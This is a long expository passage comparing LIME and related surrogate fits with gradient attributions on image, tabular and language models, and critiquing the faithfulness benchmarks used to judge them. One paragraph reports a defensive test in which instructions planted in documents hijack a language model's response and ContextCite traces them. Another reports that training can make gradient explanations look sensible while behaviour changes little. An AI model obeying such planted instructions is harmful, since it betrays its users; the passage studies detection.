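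### What happens as the width shrinks

With continuous noise, shrinking the width turns the fitted weights into the gradient. On/off features prevent this because the nearest variation to the instance still has a whole word or region missing. As the width falls, variations with two or more features off lose influence much faster than those with one off. In the limit, only the instance and the single removals matter, and a linear model can match all of them exactly. The weight of each feature is then

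w_j = f(instance) − f(instance without feature j)

Lin and colleagues also give this limit, which they call leave-one-out. In the three-word review, the weight of "superb" on the probability scale falls from 0.439 in a very wide neighbourhood to 0.266 at the default width, then towards 0.117 as the neighbourhood narrows further, but it never approaches the gradient of 0.0099. With only two features, the default width is very close to the limit. The fit then gives each feature a weight of 0.999 when the model is x₁x₂, which needs both features, and 0.001 when either feature is sufficient, so in this case the narrow fit does distinguish "both" from "either".

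The limit holds only if the fit has no penalty and the sample includes the pictures with a single region missing. The package meets neither condition for a typical image. With 72 regions, it would practically never draw such a picture. At a width of 0.05, a picture with half its regions missing has a sample weight of about 0.00000004. Even the most intact of 1,000 variations, with roughly a third of its regions missing, has a sample weight of only about 0.002. The ridge penalty of 1 is far larger than anything the variations contribute, so it pushes all the region weights towards zero and leaves only a constant equal to the model's output for the original picture. A smaller penalty would not help much, because such tiny sample weights leave the regression with too little information for a stable solution, as Tan and colleagues point out.

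Garreau and von Luxburg also report that the weights for binned tables go to zero as the width shrinks. This can't be true in general for the unpenalized fit, because their formula for linear models does not contain the width. The penalty and the limited number of variations could explain the zeros in their experiments.

The collapse can also happen without on/off features. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) turned off binning and explained a random forest that classified wines. At a width of 0.1, every weight was zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. They traced the problem partly to LIME separating sampling from weighting. LIME draws the same variations whatever the width, then discounts the distant ones, so when nearly all of them are distant, there is almost nothing left to fit.

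### The s-LIME repair

Gaudel and colleagues propose s-LIME (smoothed LIME), which draws the variations close to the instance and gives them equal weight. For images, each region gets a random fade level between 1 − σ and 1, where σ is the width. A level of 0.9 mixes 90% of the original region with 10% of the replacement, which is black in their experiments. The explanation still uses whole regions as features, so it is as easy to read as before. For tables, s-LIME drops the ranges and adds Gaussian noise to the original features, much as C-LIME does.

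If the model is differentiable, the s-LIME weights approach the derivatives with respect to the fade levels as σ shrinks. These derivatives are the grouped gradient, so s-LIME with a small σ saturates as the gradient does. For example, suppose two image regions replace "superb" and "moving" in the earlier formula. On the probability scale, each region's s-LIME weight is 0.47 at σ = 1, 0.088 at σ = 0.5 and 0.015 at σ = 0.1, and it approaches 0.0099 as σ tends to 0.

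Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods on several kinds of data, each at the width that gave it the highest average R-squared:

| Model and data | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, small colour photographs | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| VGG16, handwritten digits | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet, brightness of stars over time | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Small neural network, diabetes records | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, criminal records | 0.30 | 0.30 |

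s-LIME does better on these numbers partly because they measure how well a plane fits the neighbourhood, and a smooth model is easier to fit over slight fades than over complete removals. A high R-squared for slight fades does not show that the weights predict what happens when a region is removed completely. The best widths for three inputs to the ResNet were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so no single width would have suited all three.

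A fairer comparison used models whose important features were known. For a logistic regression on the criminal records, s-LIME found all of the important features and LIME found 52%. The exact gradient would also have found them all, as it would for any logistic regression. For a decision tree on the same data, the two methods were almost level, at 66% and 65%. A tree's output is constant around most instances, so a narrow s-LIME neighbourhood gives only zero coefficients.

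Gaudel and colleagues say that s-LIME cannot be defined for text, because a word is either present or absent. Someone with access to a network's embeddings could fade the embeddings instead, but they would normally have access to the gradient too. The main use of narrow s-LIME is therefore to estimate the grouped gradient of a smooth image or tabular model that can only be queried.

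## Experiments on image and tabular models that compare the two

The best-known experiment in which LIME outperforms a gradient is the recall test that Ribeiro and colleagues ran in 2016 on book and DVD reviews. Using 15,000 variations of each review, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that each classifier used, and the gradient baseline recovered far fewer. But the baseline used the gradient of a Parzen approximation to the classifier, not the classifier's own gradient. The comparison is fair for someone who can only query the classifier, but it does not show that LIME recovers more of these words than a plain gradient would.

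The same baseline, the Parzen gradient, did much better in another experiment from the paper. Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user then had to reach the same verdict from the explanation alone, by discounting the untrustworthy features it listed. On an F1 scale from 0 to 100, which combines precision and recall, the Parzen gradient scored 84.0 for a logistic regression on the book reviews, 87.6 for a nearest-neighbour classifier and 94.3 for a random forest. LIME scored higher each time, but by at most 5.7 points on the forest. A user can therefore predict fairly well whether removing features will change the label, even from an explanation that misses many of the words the model uses.

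The 2016 results are now mainly of historical interest, because later experiments compare LIME and its relatives with exact gradients.

### Agreement on small tabular networks

Agarwal and colleagues compared C-LIME, the fit on Gaussian noise, with the averaged gradient of the same network. They used three classification tasks: labeling simulated points with two features, predicting bankruptcy for 10,503 Polish companies (15 features), and predicting whether 12,330 visits to online shops would end in a purchase (11 features). They used small networks, with ten units in each hidden layer. For each test instance, they summed the absolute differences between the two sets of weights, then averaged these sums across instances.

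The distance between the two explanations shrank on all three tasks as the number of variations grew, and about 100 variations were enough for a close match. The theory guarantees a match only with far more variations. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, the same as the standardised features in the two real datasets, so the match did not depend on a very narrow neighbourhood.

On the bankruptcy data, the two methods needed fewer variations to match when the noise was narrower. The theoretical bound predicts that very narrow neighbourhoods need more variations, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to worst-case assumptions in their proof. A rough calculation supports the experimental result. With n variations of width s, the standard error of a fitted weight is about the typical error of the plane divided by s√n. For a smooth model, the plane's error shrinks in proportion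 to s², so the standard error shrinks in proportion to s. The standard error of the averaged gradient also shrinks in proportion to s, because gradients vary less over a smaller area. The methods needed more variations to match when Agarwal and colleagues stopped training the network early, at an accuracy of 86% instead of 96%.

Han and colleagues compared seven explanation methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, on 100 test instances. Their main example was a network with three hidden layers that predicted a country's life expectancy from 20 health, economic and demographic features, using 2,938 observations from the World Health Organization. The plain and averaged gradients gave similar explanations, while LIME's resembled those of Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. The researchers found much the same grouping on 9,871 applications for home-equity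 loans.

This grouping separates slopes from contributions. A slope is the effect of changing a feature by one unit, and a contribution is the effect of the feature's whole value. The grouping does not separate fits from gradients, since LIME's group includes two gradient methods. For these networks, multiplying the gradient by the input moved it from one group to the other.

When Han and colleagues replaced the network with a linear regression on the same data, the results matched their theory. The plain and averaged gradients recovered the regression's weights, and LIME recovered each weight multiplied by its feature's value.

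### Agreement on image classifiers

On images, the gradient-based method most similar to LIME sums integrated gradients over each region. Garreau and Mardaoui measured how often the two methods pick the same regions. They explained the most likely class for each of 1,000 small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset and 1,000 photographs from the 2017 ImageNet contest, then listed the regions with the largest positive weights under each method. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

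| Network | Images | Layers | Overlap of top five | Overlap of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-style | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-style | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| VGG-style | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

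The index makes the agreement look weaker than it is. A value of 0.35 means that the two lists share about 2.6 of their five regions. Two random lists of five drawn from 60 regions would share about 0.4 regions on average and have an index of 0.05. For lists of ten, Garreau and Mardaoui put chance at 0.06, but two random lists would have an index of about 0.09. InceptionV3 is well above chance on both measures. When the two methods chose different regions, these were often close together in the picture. The sizes of the weights, however, were quite different.

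Within each set of images, the overlap falls as depth increases. The largest drop, from 0.71 to 0.43, coincides with the change from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, whose images have 87 times as many pixels, so depth may not be the main cause. Sampling noise in LIME probably explains only a small part of the gap, because Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) found in *Inpainting Insights* that repeated LIME runs on InceptionV3 ranked the most important regions in similar orders.

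The choice of output may matter more. Garreau and Mardaoui explained class probabilities, which saturate when the network is confident, and the two methods might agree more closely on log-odds. The three ImageNet networks date from 2016 to 2018, so the figures come from an older generation of classifiers. The figures apply to integrated gradients, not to the gradient at a single point, which Garreau and Mardaoui had already rejected as an approximation to LIME.

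### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

An overlap of 0.35 does not show which of the two explanations is better. To test this, researchers usually alter the features that an explanation ranks as important, or those it ranks as unimportant, and measure how much the model's output changes. The result depends heavily on how they alter the features.

One reason is that no linear explanation of a non-linear model can be accurate in every neighbourhood, a result Han and colleagues call their no free lunch theorem. They illustrated it with the life-expectancy network. For each of 100 instances, they changed only the features that an explanation ranked lowest, so a better explanation left the output closer to its original value. They either set these features to zero or added Gaussian noise and averaged the result over many draws. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times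 input did well when the features were set to zero, while the plain and averaged gradients did best with noise. The same pattern held when they changed the highest-ranked features instead, and on their other models and datasets.

This reversal can happen even when the model is linear, where the theorem does not apply, so the theorem is not needed to explain it. One example is f(x₁, x₂) = 10x₁ + 2x₂ at the instance (0.1, 3).

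| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 10 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, and LIME with zero as the replacement | 1 | 6 |
| Change in output when the feature becomes zero | 1 | 6 |
| Average size of the change under noise of width 1 | 8.0 | 1.6 |

Both explanations are correct, but LIME would get a perfect score on a test that sets features to zero, which would rank x₂ first, while the gradient would get one on a test that adds noise, which would rank x₁ first. The reversal in Han and colleagues' experiment may therefore come largely from the difference between slopes and contributions, so it is weak evidence that curvature makes the two methods disagree. It also doesn't show that fitting a surrogate works better than differentiating the model when features are removed, because gradient times input was among the winners.

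### What a deletion benchmark measures

Most benchmarks of explanations delete features in order of importance and replace them with zero, an average or a blank colour. LIME has an advantage over a plain gradient in these tests because it fits its weights using the same kind of change. A fair comparison would therefore give both methods the same replacement value, regions and output, and use the grouped gradient instead of the plain one.

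A test can closely resemble the explanation method it evaluates. Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets. They used a score called selectivity, which is computed by replacing features with a baseline one at a time in order of importance. Feature ablation also scores each feature by replacing it and recording the change in the model's output. If both use the same baseline, the first step of the test repeats a measurement that the explanation already contains. The benchmark had no gradient method, so it cannot show how LIME compares with a gradient.

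Deletion tests can also miss features that matter. Han and colleagues point out that on/off variations fail for some periodic models. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 1, LIME with zero as the replacement value would give the feature no weight, and a deletion test would score that weight as correct. Yet the gradient there is −π, and raising x to 1.5 would lower the output to −1. Few real models are this regular, but the example shows that a perfect deletion score reflects the model's output only at the two values the test compares.

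LIME can miss an important region of an image because of the colour used to replace it. Lindl and colleagues tested eight replacement colours, including black and the average colours of the region and the whole picture, on a photograph that InceptionV3 classified as "band-aid". None of the eight LIME explanations ranked the band-aid as the most important region, although the plain gradient pointed to it. The researchers suggest that LIME fails when a replacement looks too much like the original, or when the outline of the missing region reveals what was there.

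To fix this, Lindl and colleagues filled the missing regions with LaMa, a neural network that paints in a plausible background. LIME then ranked the band-aid first. They also tested 100 photographs with a score that compares the size of the smallest rectangle around the highlighted regions with the probability that the network assigns to the cropped picture. Lower scores are better, and the average was −1.82 for their best setting and −1.63 for ordinary LIME. At equal probability, this difference corresponds to a rectangle about 17% smaller. They displayed the gradients but did not score them, so the band-aid is only one example of the gradient being more informative, and how often this happens was not measured.

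### Scores on a vision transformer

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares exact gradients with a fit on image regions, using the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 565 test photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. The fit was Kernel SHAP, a method related to LIME, with 80 regions and 2,208 variations per photograph. An averaged gradient used 50 noisy copies of each photograph, with noise equal to 20% of the input range.

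| Measure | Plain gradient | Averaged gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, first 5% (lower is better) | 8.45 | 8.10 | 8.29 |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | 8.08 | 7.02 | 7.50 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 6.03 | 5.03 | 5.14 |
| Share of attribution on the object | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Highest-scoring pixel lies on the object | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

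Pixel flipping is a deletion test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how far the class score falls. The plain gradient did worse than Kernel SHAP on every measure. The averaged gradient did better than Kernel SHAP on all three deletion measures, but the difference in selectivity was within the margin of error. On this network, the plain gradient seems to have done poorly more because it was computed at a single point than because it uses derivatives.

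The averaged gradient may lead because pixel flipping removes separate pixels, while Kernel SHAP learns from deletions of whole regions. Every pixel in a Kernel SHAP region has the same score, so the explanation gives no order within the region. The table does not show how well the gradient would do if it were summed over the same 80 regions. Each method's settings were chosen for how well they located the object, so other settings might have produced better deletion scores.

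The last row of the table exaggerates Kernel SHAP's advantage. A hit requires only one pixel of the highest-scoring region to lie on the object, and a region can be large. *Playing the Network Backward* corrected for this by scoring a random pixel from the region instead. Kernel SHAP then fell below one of the paper's own methods, which had scored 0.86 on the original version.

Such rankings also depend on the cut-off that turns a map of scores into a highlighted area, such as the top 5% of pixels. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) found that the performance of gradient maps changed with the cut-off, while LIME's stayed the same at every cut-off tested because LIME scores whole regions. A benchmark with only one cut-off can therefore rank LIME above or below a gradient method for reasons unrelated to the network.

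### When the object is not what the network uses

Scoring explanations by how well they locate the object assumes that a good explanation highlights what people would name in the picture. This assumption fails if the network has learned a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted shortcuts in pictures of clothes placed on photographic backgrounds. The clue to the right answer was a coloured square in a corner, a matching type of background or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the clue matched the class 95% of the time. They trained a ResNet18 and a vision transformer on these pictures and explained both with plain gradients, averaged gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

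The ResNet18 relied heavily on the coloured square, so an explanation that highlighted the square was faithful, though it would score badly for locating the clothes. Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test that replaced pixels with an average value. On the ResNet18, scores were often high before any special training, especially for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. On the vision transformer, these methods started from lower scores in several settings. A ranking of LIME and gradients on one network may therefore not hold on another, even with the same pictures and test.

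In the main part of their experiment, Dembinsky and colleagues showed that training can change a network's gradients without changing its behaviour much. They penalised the network for gradients that fell outside the clothes, or rewarded it for gradient maps that matched the clothes' outline. This raised the share of attribution on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average. The increase was clear in all three gradient methods, but weaker and less consistent in LIME, SHAP and occlusion. Accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned clues rose by at most 1.6 points on average.

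If developers have trained a network to produce sensible-looking gradients, its gradient is no longer an independent check on what the network uses. This is a good reason to run LIME even though the model is differentiable. LIME is a better check in this case because the training did not target it directly, although developers could probably target LIME's weights too.

Better behaviour did not guarantee higher faithfulness scores either. Training the network on pictures showing only the clothes raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, but when the background clue was strongest, it lowered the faithfulness scores of all six explanation methods. In another case, a mixture of training methods made the network rely more on the clothes and less on the coloured square. The explanations shifted towards the clothes even more than the network's behaviour did, yet their faithfulness scores fell.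 Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that such a score measures how sensitive a network is to one type of change, and does not show that an explanation is right in general.

Tests that take their correct answers from the data have a similar weakness on tabular models. A suppressor variable is unrelated to the target by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose x₁ is the target plus measurement noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The best model is then f = x₁ − x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give importance to suppressors. The plain gradient, here (1, −1), does too. A benchmark that counts x₂ as irrelevant would mark both explanations as wrong, although both describe the model correctly.

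### How wide a neighbourhood a plane can cover

The tests so far compare feature rankings. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, instead measured how far the fitted model's predictions were from the original model's. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine, diabetes and credit, and models that included a neural network with three hidden layers of 100 units. For each instance and width, they drew 50,000 new variations and calculated the root-mean-square error between the two models' predicted probabilities.

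They compared LIME with two alternatives. LEMON also fits a plane, but draws its variations directly from the neighbourhood, whereas LIME draws them from a much larger area and gives distant ones less weight. Their own method, HF-LIME, samples in the same way as LEMON but fits a surface made of flat pieces that can bend where they meet. Averaging their results for the neural network over the five datasets gives these errors:

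| Width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| LIME's default (2.25 to 4.24) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

At the default width, LIME's average error is larger than that of a model that always predicts a probability of 0.5. Such a model's error can never exceed 0.5, while LIME's was 0.985 on the breast cancer data. Shrestha and colleagues say that the default width is too large to count as local. But LEMON's average error at the same width was less than half of LIME's, so most of LIME's error there seems to come from where it samples.

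Allowing the surface to bend helped much less at the default width, lowering the average error only from 0.25 to 0.24. The results of Shrestha and colleagues include exceptions to their claim that HF-LIME had the lowest error in every case. For example, for the neural network on the breast cancer data, LEMON's plane had an error of 0.228 at the default width, compared with 0.287 for HF-LIME.

This experiment did not test a gradient, but the results for LEMON suggest where one would be adequate. LEMON's variations are spread equally in all directions, so for a smooth network its weights are a weighted average of nearby gradients. On the wine data, its plane differed from the network's probabilities by only 0.007 at a width of 0.1, and the tangent plane would probably do about as well. A small error can also mean that the output hardly changes over such a short distance, so a fair test would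 compare both planes with a constant prediction. At the default width, LEMON's error on the same data was 0.273. A tangent plane could not do better than the best-fitting plane over that range, and it could easily do much worse.

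## Experiments on language models

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word can't be changed by a small amount, so a language model's gradient has to be taken with respect to the tokens' embeddings. This gives thousands of derivatives per token, which must then be reduced to a single score. A local linear model avoids this step because it is fitted only to the language model's outputs when whole words or sentences are deleted.

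### Reducing an embedding gradient to one score

Suppose F is the output to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the numbers in one token's embedding, and g₁, g₂ and so on the derivatives of F with respect to them. Researchers mostly use three reductions:

- The L1 norm is |g₁| + |g₂| + …
- The L2 norm is √(g₁² + g₂² + …)
- Gradient times input is g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …

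The table applies them to three invented tokens whose embeddings have only two numbers each.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| B | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | 6 | 4.24 | 0 |
| C | (1, 2) | (−0.5, −0.4) | 0.9 | 0.64 | −1.3 |

B has by far the largest norm. The L2 norm of the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the embedding moves in its most sensitive direction, so a high value means that some replacement for the token could change the output a lot, but not that removing the token would. Gradient times input estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros, and this estimate is zero for B. Its sign also shows that A supports the answer and C counts against it, although their norms are similar.

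People usually score a sentence by adding up the scores of its tokens. If each token's score is a norm, every token adds a positive amount, so a long sentence tends to score higher than a short one even when the long one is irrelevant.

### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, adapted LIME to language models that answer questions from documents in their prompt. These documents are the context. The method, ContextCite, finds the parts of the context that led the model to make a particular statement:

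1. Split the context into d parts, called sources. These are usually sentences.
2. Let the model respond to the full context, and choose a statement from the response.
3. Create random versions of the context, keeping each source with probability ½.
4. Run the model on each version and record the probability p that it gives to the original statement, with the earlier part of the response held fixed.
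5. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
6. Fit a linear model to the on/off variables with the Lasso, and use its weights as the scores.

In the fourth step, the model scores the old response rather than writing a new one. This takes one forward pass (a single run of the network) for each version.

ContextCite is less local than LIME because it weights all variations equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to those close to the instance. For a context of 98 sentences, about 95% of the random versions keep between 39 and 59 of them. The fitted weights therefore describe how the model behaves with roughly half of its context, while a gradient describes how it behaves with all of it.

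In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random sets of sentences from the context many times and plotted the log-odds of the answer. The points formed four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. Removing both sentences had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

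### Why 32 calls can be enough for 98 sentences

ContextCite needed only 32 forward passes for this example. Ordinary least squares would fail because 32 equations cannot determine 98 unknown weights, but the Lasso can still find a good answer if most of the true weights are close to zero.

The simplest case is a response that depends on a single sentence. Each random version contains about half of the sentences, and the model's output shows whether the important one is among them. Seven well-chosen versions would be enough to identify one sentence out of 98, because seven yes-or-no results can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. Twice as many sentences would require only one more version.

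If k of the d sources matter, a known result for the Lasso implies that the number of calls must grow roughly in proportion to k·log(d). The result applies because ContextCite removes sources independently, which keeps the on/off variables uncorrelated. The formula omits a constant, so it shows only how the number of calls grows. With k fixed, going from 98 sentences to 872, the longest context in the tests, would increase the number of calls by less than 50%.

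The argument depends on k being small. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and found that few removals changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two, even in long contexts. When each word was a source, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods on a reading-comprehension dataset, but its weights predicted the effects of removals less well. A statement may depend on many words at once, and words depend on each other more than sentences do.

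### The tests against gradients, attention and leave-one-out

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with four simpler methods. Leave-one-out removes each source in turn and records how much the response's log-probability falls. The attention method sums the model's attention weights on each source, averaged over all attention heads. The gradient method takes the L1 norm of the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the source's embeddings. The fourth measures how similar in meaning each source is to the statement.

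The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. In TyDi QA, the model answers a question from a Wikipedia article, which averages 166 sentences. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, which together average 42 sentences. In CNN DailyMail, the model summarizes a news article, which averages 32 sentences.

The experiments used two measures. The top-k drop is the fall in the statement's log-probability when the k highest-scoring sources are removed, for k = 1, 3 and 5. The linear datamodeling score is computed by removing random sets of sources, adding up the scores of those that remain each time, and checking whether these sums rank the resulting versions in the same order as the model's actual probabilities.

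With only 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat all four other methods on both measures, and using 64, 128 or 256 calls could improve its results further. The attention method came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Results were similar for Mistral-7B, for another question-answering dataset, and in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

For k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it measures exactly what the test measures. ContextCite's advantage at larger k may come from repeated information. If two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, while ContextCite gives each about half of the full effect, as in the earlier rule about the lawyer from Palm Coast. This advantage shrinks with more repetition, and with five such sentences, each would get only 1/16 of the full effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect a linear model to fail when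 many sources contain the same information.

The reduction in calls compared with leave-one-out depends on the length of the context. On TyDi QA, 32 calls are about a fifth of the average number that leave-one-out needs, while on CNN DailyMail the two methods need about the same number.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite by planting instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, then checking whether ContextCite ranked the planted text first. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of computer-optimised ones, with only about 20 attacks of each type. Most of the failures they describe involved attacks that only partly changed the response. This is good evidence that the fit finds a single dominant cause, but they did not test a gradient on the same attacks.

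### Was the comparison fair to the gradient?

The gradient's poor results come both from the gradient itself and from reducing it to a score with the L1 norm. The norm does not distinguish a sentence that supports the statement from one that makes it less likely. The first measure removes the sources with the highest scores, so if these include a sentence that opposes the statement, the log-probability would fall by less, or even rise. The norm's bias towards long sentences adds more errors.

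But the lost sign cannot be the whole explanation, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried gradient times input, which keeps the sign, and it did worse than the L1 norm. The L2 norm also did slightly worse than the L1 norm.

One possible reason is that a zero embedding is a poor stand-in for a deleted token. Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 models rescale each embedding to a standard size before the first attention layer. Shrinking an embedding therefore changes that layer's input only slightly, whereas deleting the token would remove the embedding from that input completely. Gradient times input measures the effect of shrinking, so it misses most of a token's influence through the first layer.

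The two methods also explained different outputs, the log-odds for ContextCite and the log-probability for the gradient. This does not affect the rankings, because the gradient of the log-odds equals the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by 1/(1 − p), which is the same for every source.

The linear datamodeling score gives ContextCite a clear advantage because it tests the method on the same kind of random removals used to fit it. The top-k drop is a fairer test because it removes at most five sentences, and almost none of the contexts used for the fit are that complete. ContextCite still does well on it, which shows that a surrogate fitted to contexts missing about half their sentences also works on nearly full ones.

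The tests compared ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing sentences, with gradients computed without removing anything. They show that ContextCite is a better guide to those effects than the usual embedding gradients, but not that the linear model is the reason.

Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model to removals, but it gives the most weight to contexts that are almost full or almost empty. The sources it found were less influential than those ContextCite found, especially with few model calls. This supports the caution above, since the choice of variations and weights matters even when both methods fit a linear model.

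### Cheaper ways to estimate removal

Later work asked whether the same information is available for less computation. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, returned to leave-one-out and made it faster in four ways:

- They stored the model's internal results for the text before each removed source, which doesn't change. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times as fast.
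- They removed whole paragraphs first, then tested single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered.
- They used a smaller model from the same family to rate the large model's response.
- They used the small model to discard unimportant sources, then tested the rest on the large model.

These shortcuts work because removal effects are roughly additive and similar across model sizes within a family. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph from the prompt of Llama 3.1 70B correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Small models from a different family were less accurate. Combining the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast.

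Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested the methods on about 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering datasets. They measured how well each method found the sources with unusually large leave-one-out effects in Llama 3.1 70B. AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computing time. It also gave better results for the computing time it used than gradient norms or attention, except on Qwen 2.5 72B, where attention did well.

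This test favours AttriBoT because it measures accuracy against leave-one-out effects. ContextCite estimates a different quantity, the average effect of a source when about half of the others are missing. The test also again used the gradient's norm, which has no sign. Still, the result shows that leave-one-out effects can be estimated without fitting a linear model.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) did the fitting in advance. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each attention head in a model. A source's score is the sum of the attention it receives from each head, weighted by that head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, they created 32 versions of each of 2,000 training examples, with random parts removed, and trained the scores to predict the effects of the removals. This took about 64,000 forward passes. Afterwards, explaining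 a new response took less than half the time of one forward pass.

The AT2 experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets, with 400 examples from each. AT2 was about as accurate as ContextCite-style surrogates fitted separately to each response with many removals. It consistently beat plain attention averages and the L1 norm of the gradient. The same was true when attributing a reasoning model's final answers to its intermediate thoughts.

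AT2 suggests that a separate linear fit for each response is not essential, because a model's attention already contains much of the information once the reliable heads are known. This does not show that attention is a better basis for explanations than gradients, because AT2 was trained on 64,000 removals, while the gradient was used without training. A fairer comparison would use coefficients for the gradient scores learned from the same removals.

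### LIME and gradients on the same language models

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compared LIME with two gradient methods on seven prompts and six small models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. The gradient methods were gradient times input and gradient SHAP, which averages gradients between a baseline and the actual input. They also tested occlusion, a method called ReAgent that swaps in plausible alternative tokens, and a new score of their own.

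Their score compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token is unknown. To calculate the second probability, they try every token in the vocabulary in that position and weight each by how likely the model considers it there. They report that this score was usually better than or close to the other methods on four measures of faithfulness. They draw no conclusion about whether LIME or the gradient methods did better.

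Seven prompts would be too few to settle that question. Shilpika and colleagues' deletion test also replaced tokens instead of removing them, which is closer to how their own score works than to deletion. They point out that the other methods depend on user-chosen settings, so a different setting for LIME could change its position.

In a larger comparison of gradient methods, which did not include LIME, Huang and Chan (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets, including film reviews and open-ended questions (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*). They found a flaw in an existing measure, which treats each token's score as its probability of staying in the text. Methods that give high scores to many tokens keep more of the text, and so do better on it. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average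 and earned 0.132 for preserving the model's prediction, while the plain gradient kept 21 words and earned only 0.087.

Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling each method's scores so that all methods kept the same expected share of the text. They then measured how well the high-scoring tokens preserved the prediction and how much the prediction changed without them. The table averages the results over the five datasets.

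| Method | Preserving the prediction, one model | Preserving, the other | Changing the prediction, one model | Changing, the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

Higher is better in every column. The three gradient methods score almost the same, and on one model none of them beats random scores at finding tokens whose removal changes the prediction. On images, by contrast, integrated gradients agreed well with LIME, and multiplying the gradient by the input changed the explanation considerably.

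The contrast may come partly from the test, which treats scores as probabilities between 0 and 1 and so cannot use a negative score to mark a word as evidence against the answer. Huang and Chan also used only 16 steps for integrated gradients. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that integrated gradients on embeddings will match a fit on deleted words.

### The ranking depends on how the text is removed

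The studies above remove text in different ways. ContextCite deletes sentences, AT2 stops the model from attending to them, and Huang and Chan set embeddings to zero. Deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John.

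Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this choice matters. They compared attention with gradients on seven language models of up to eight billion parameters and four English datasets. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then computed a win rate, which is how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. A win rate of 50% is no better than chance.

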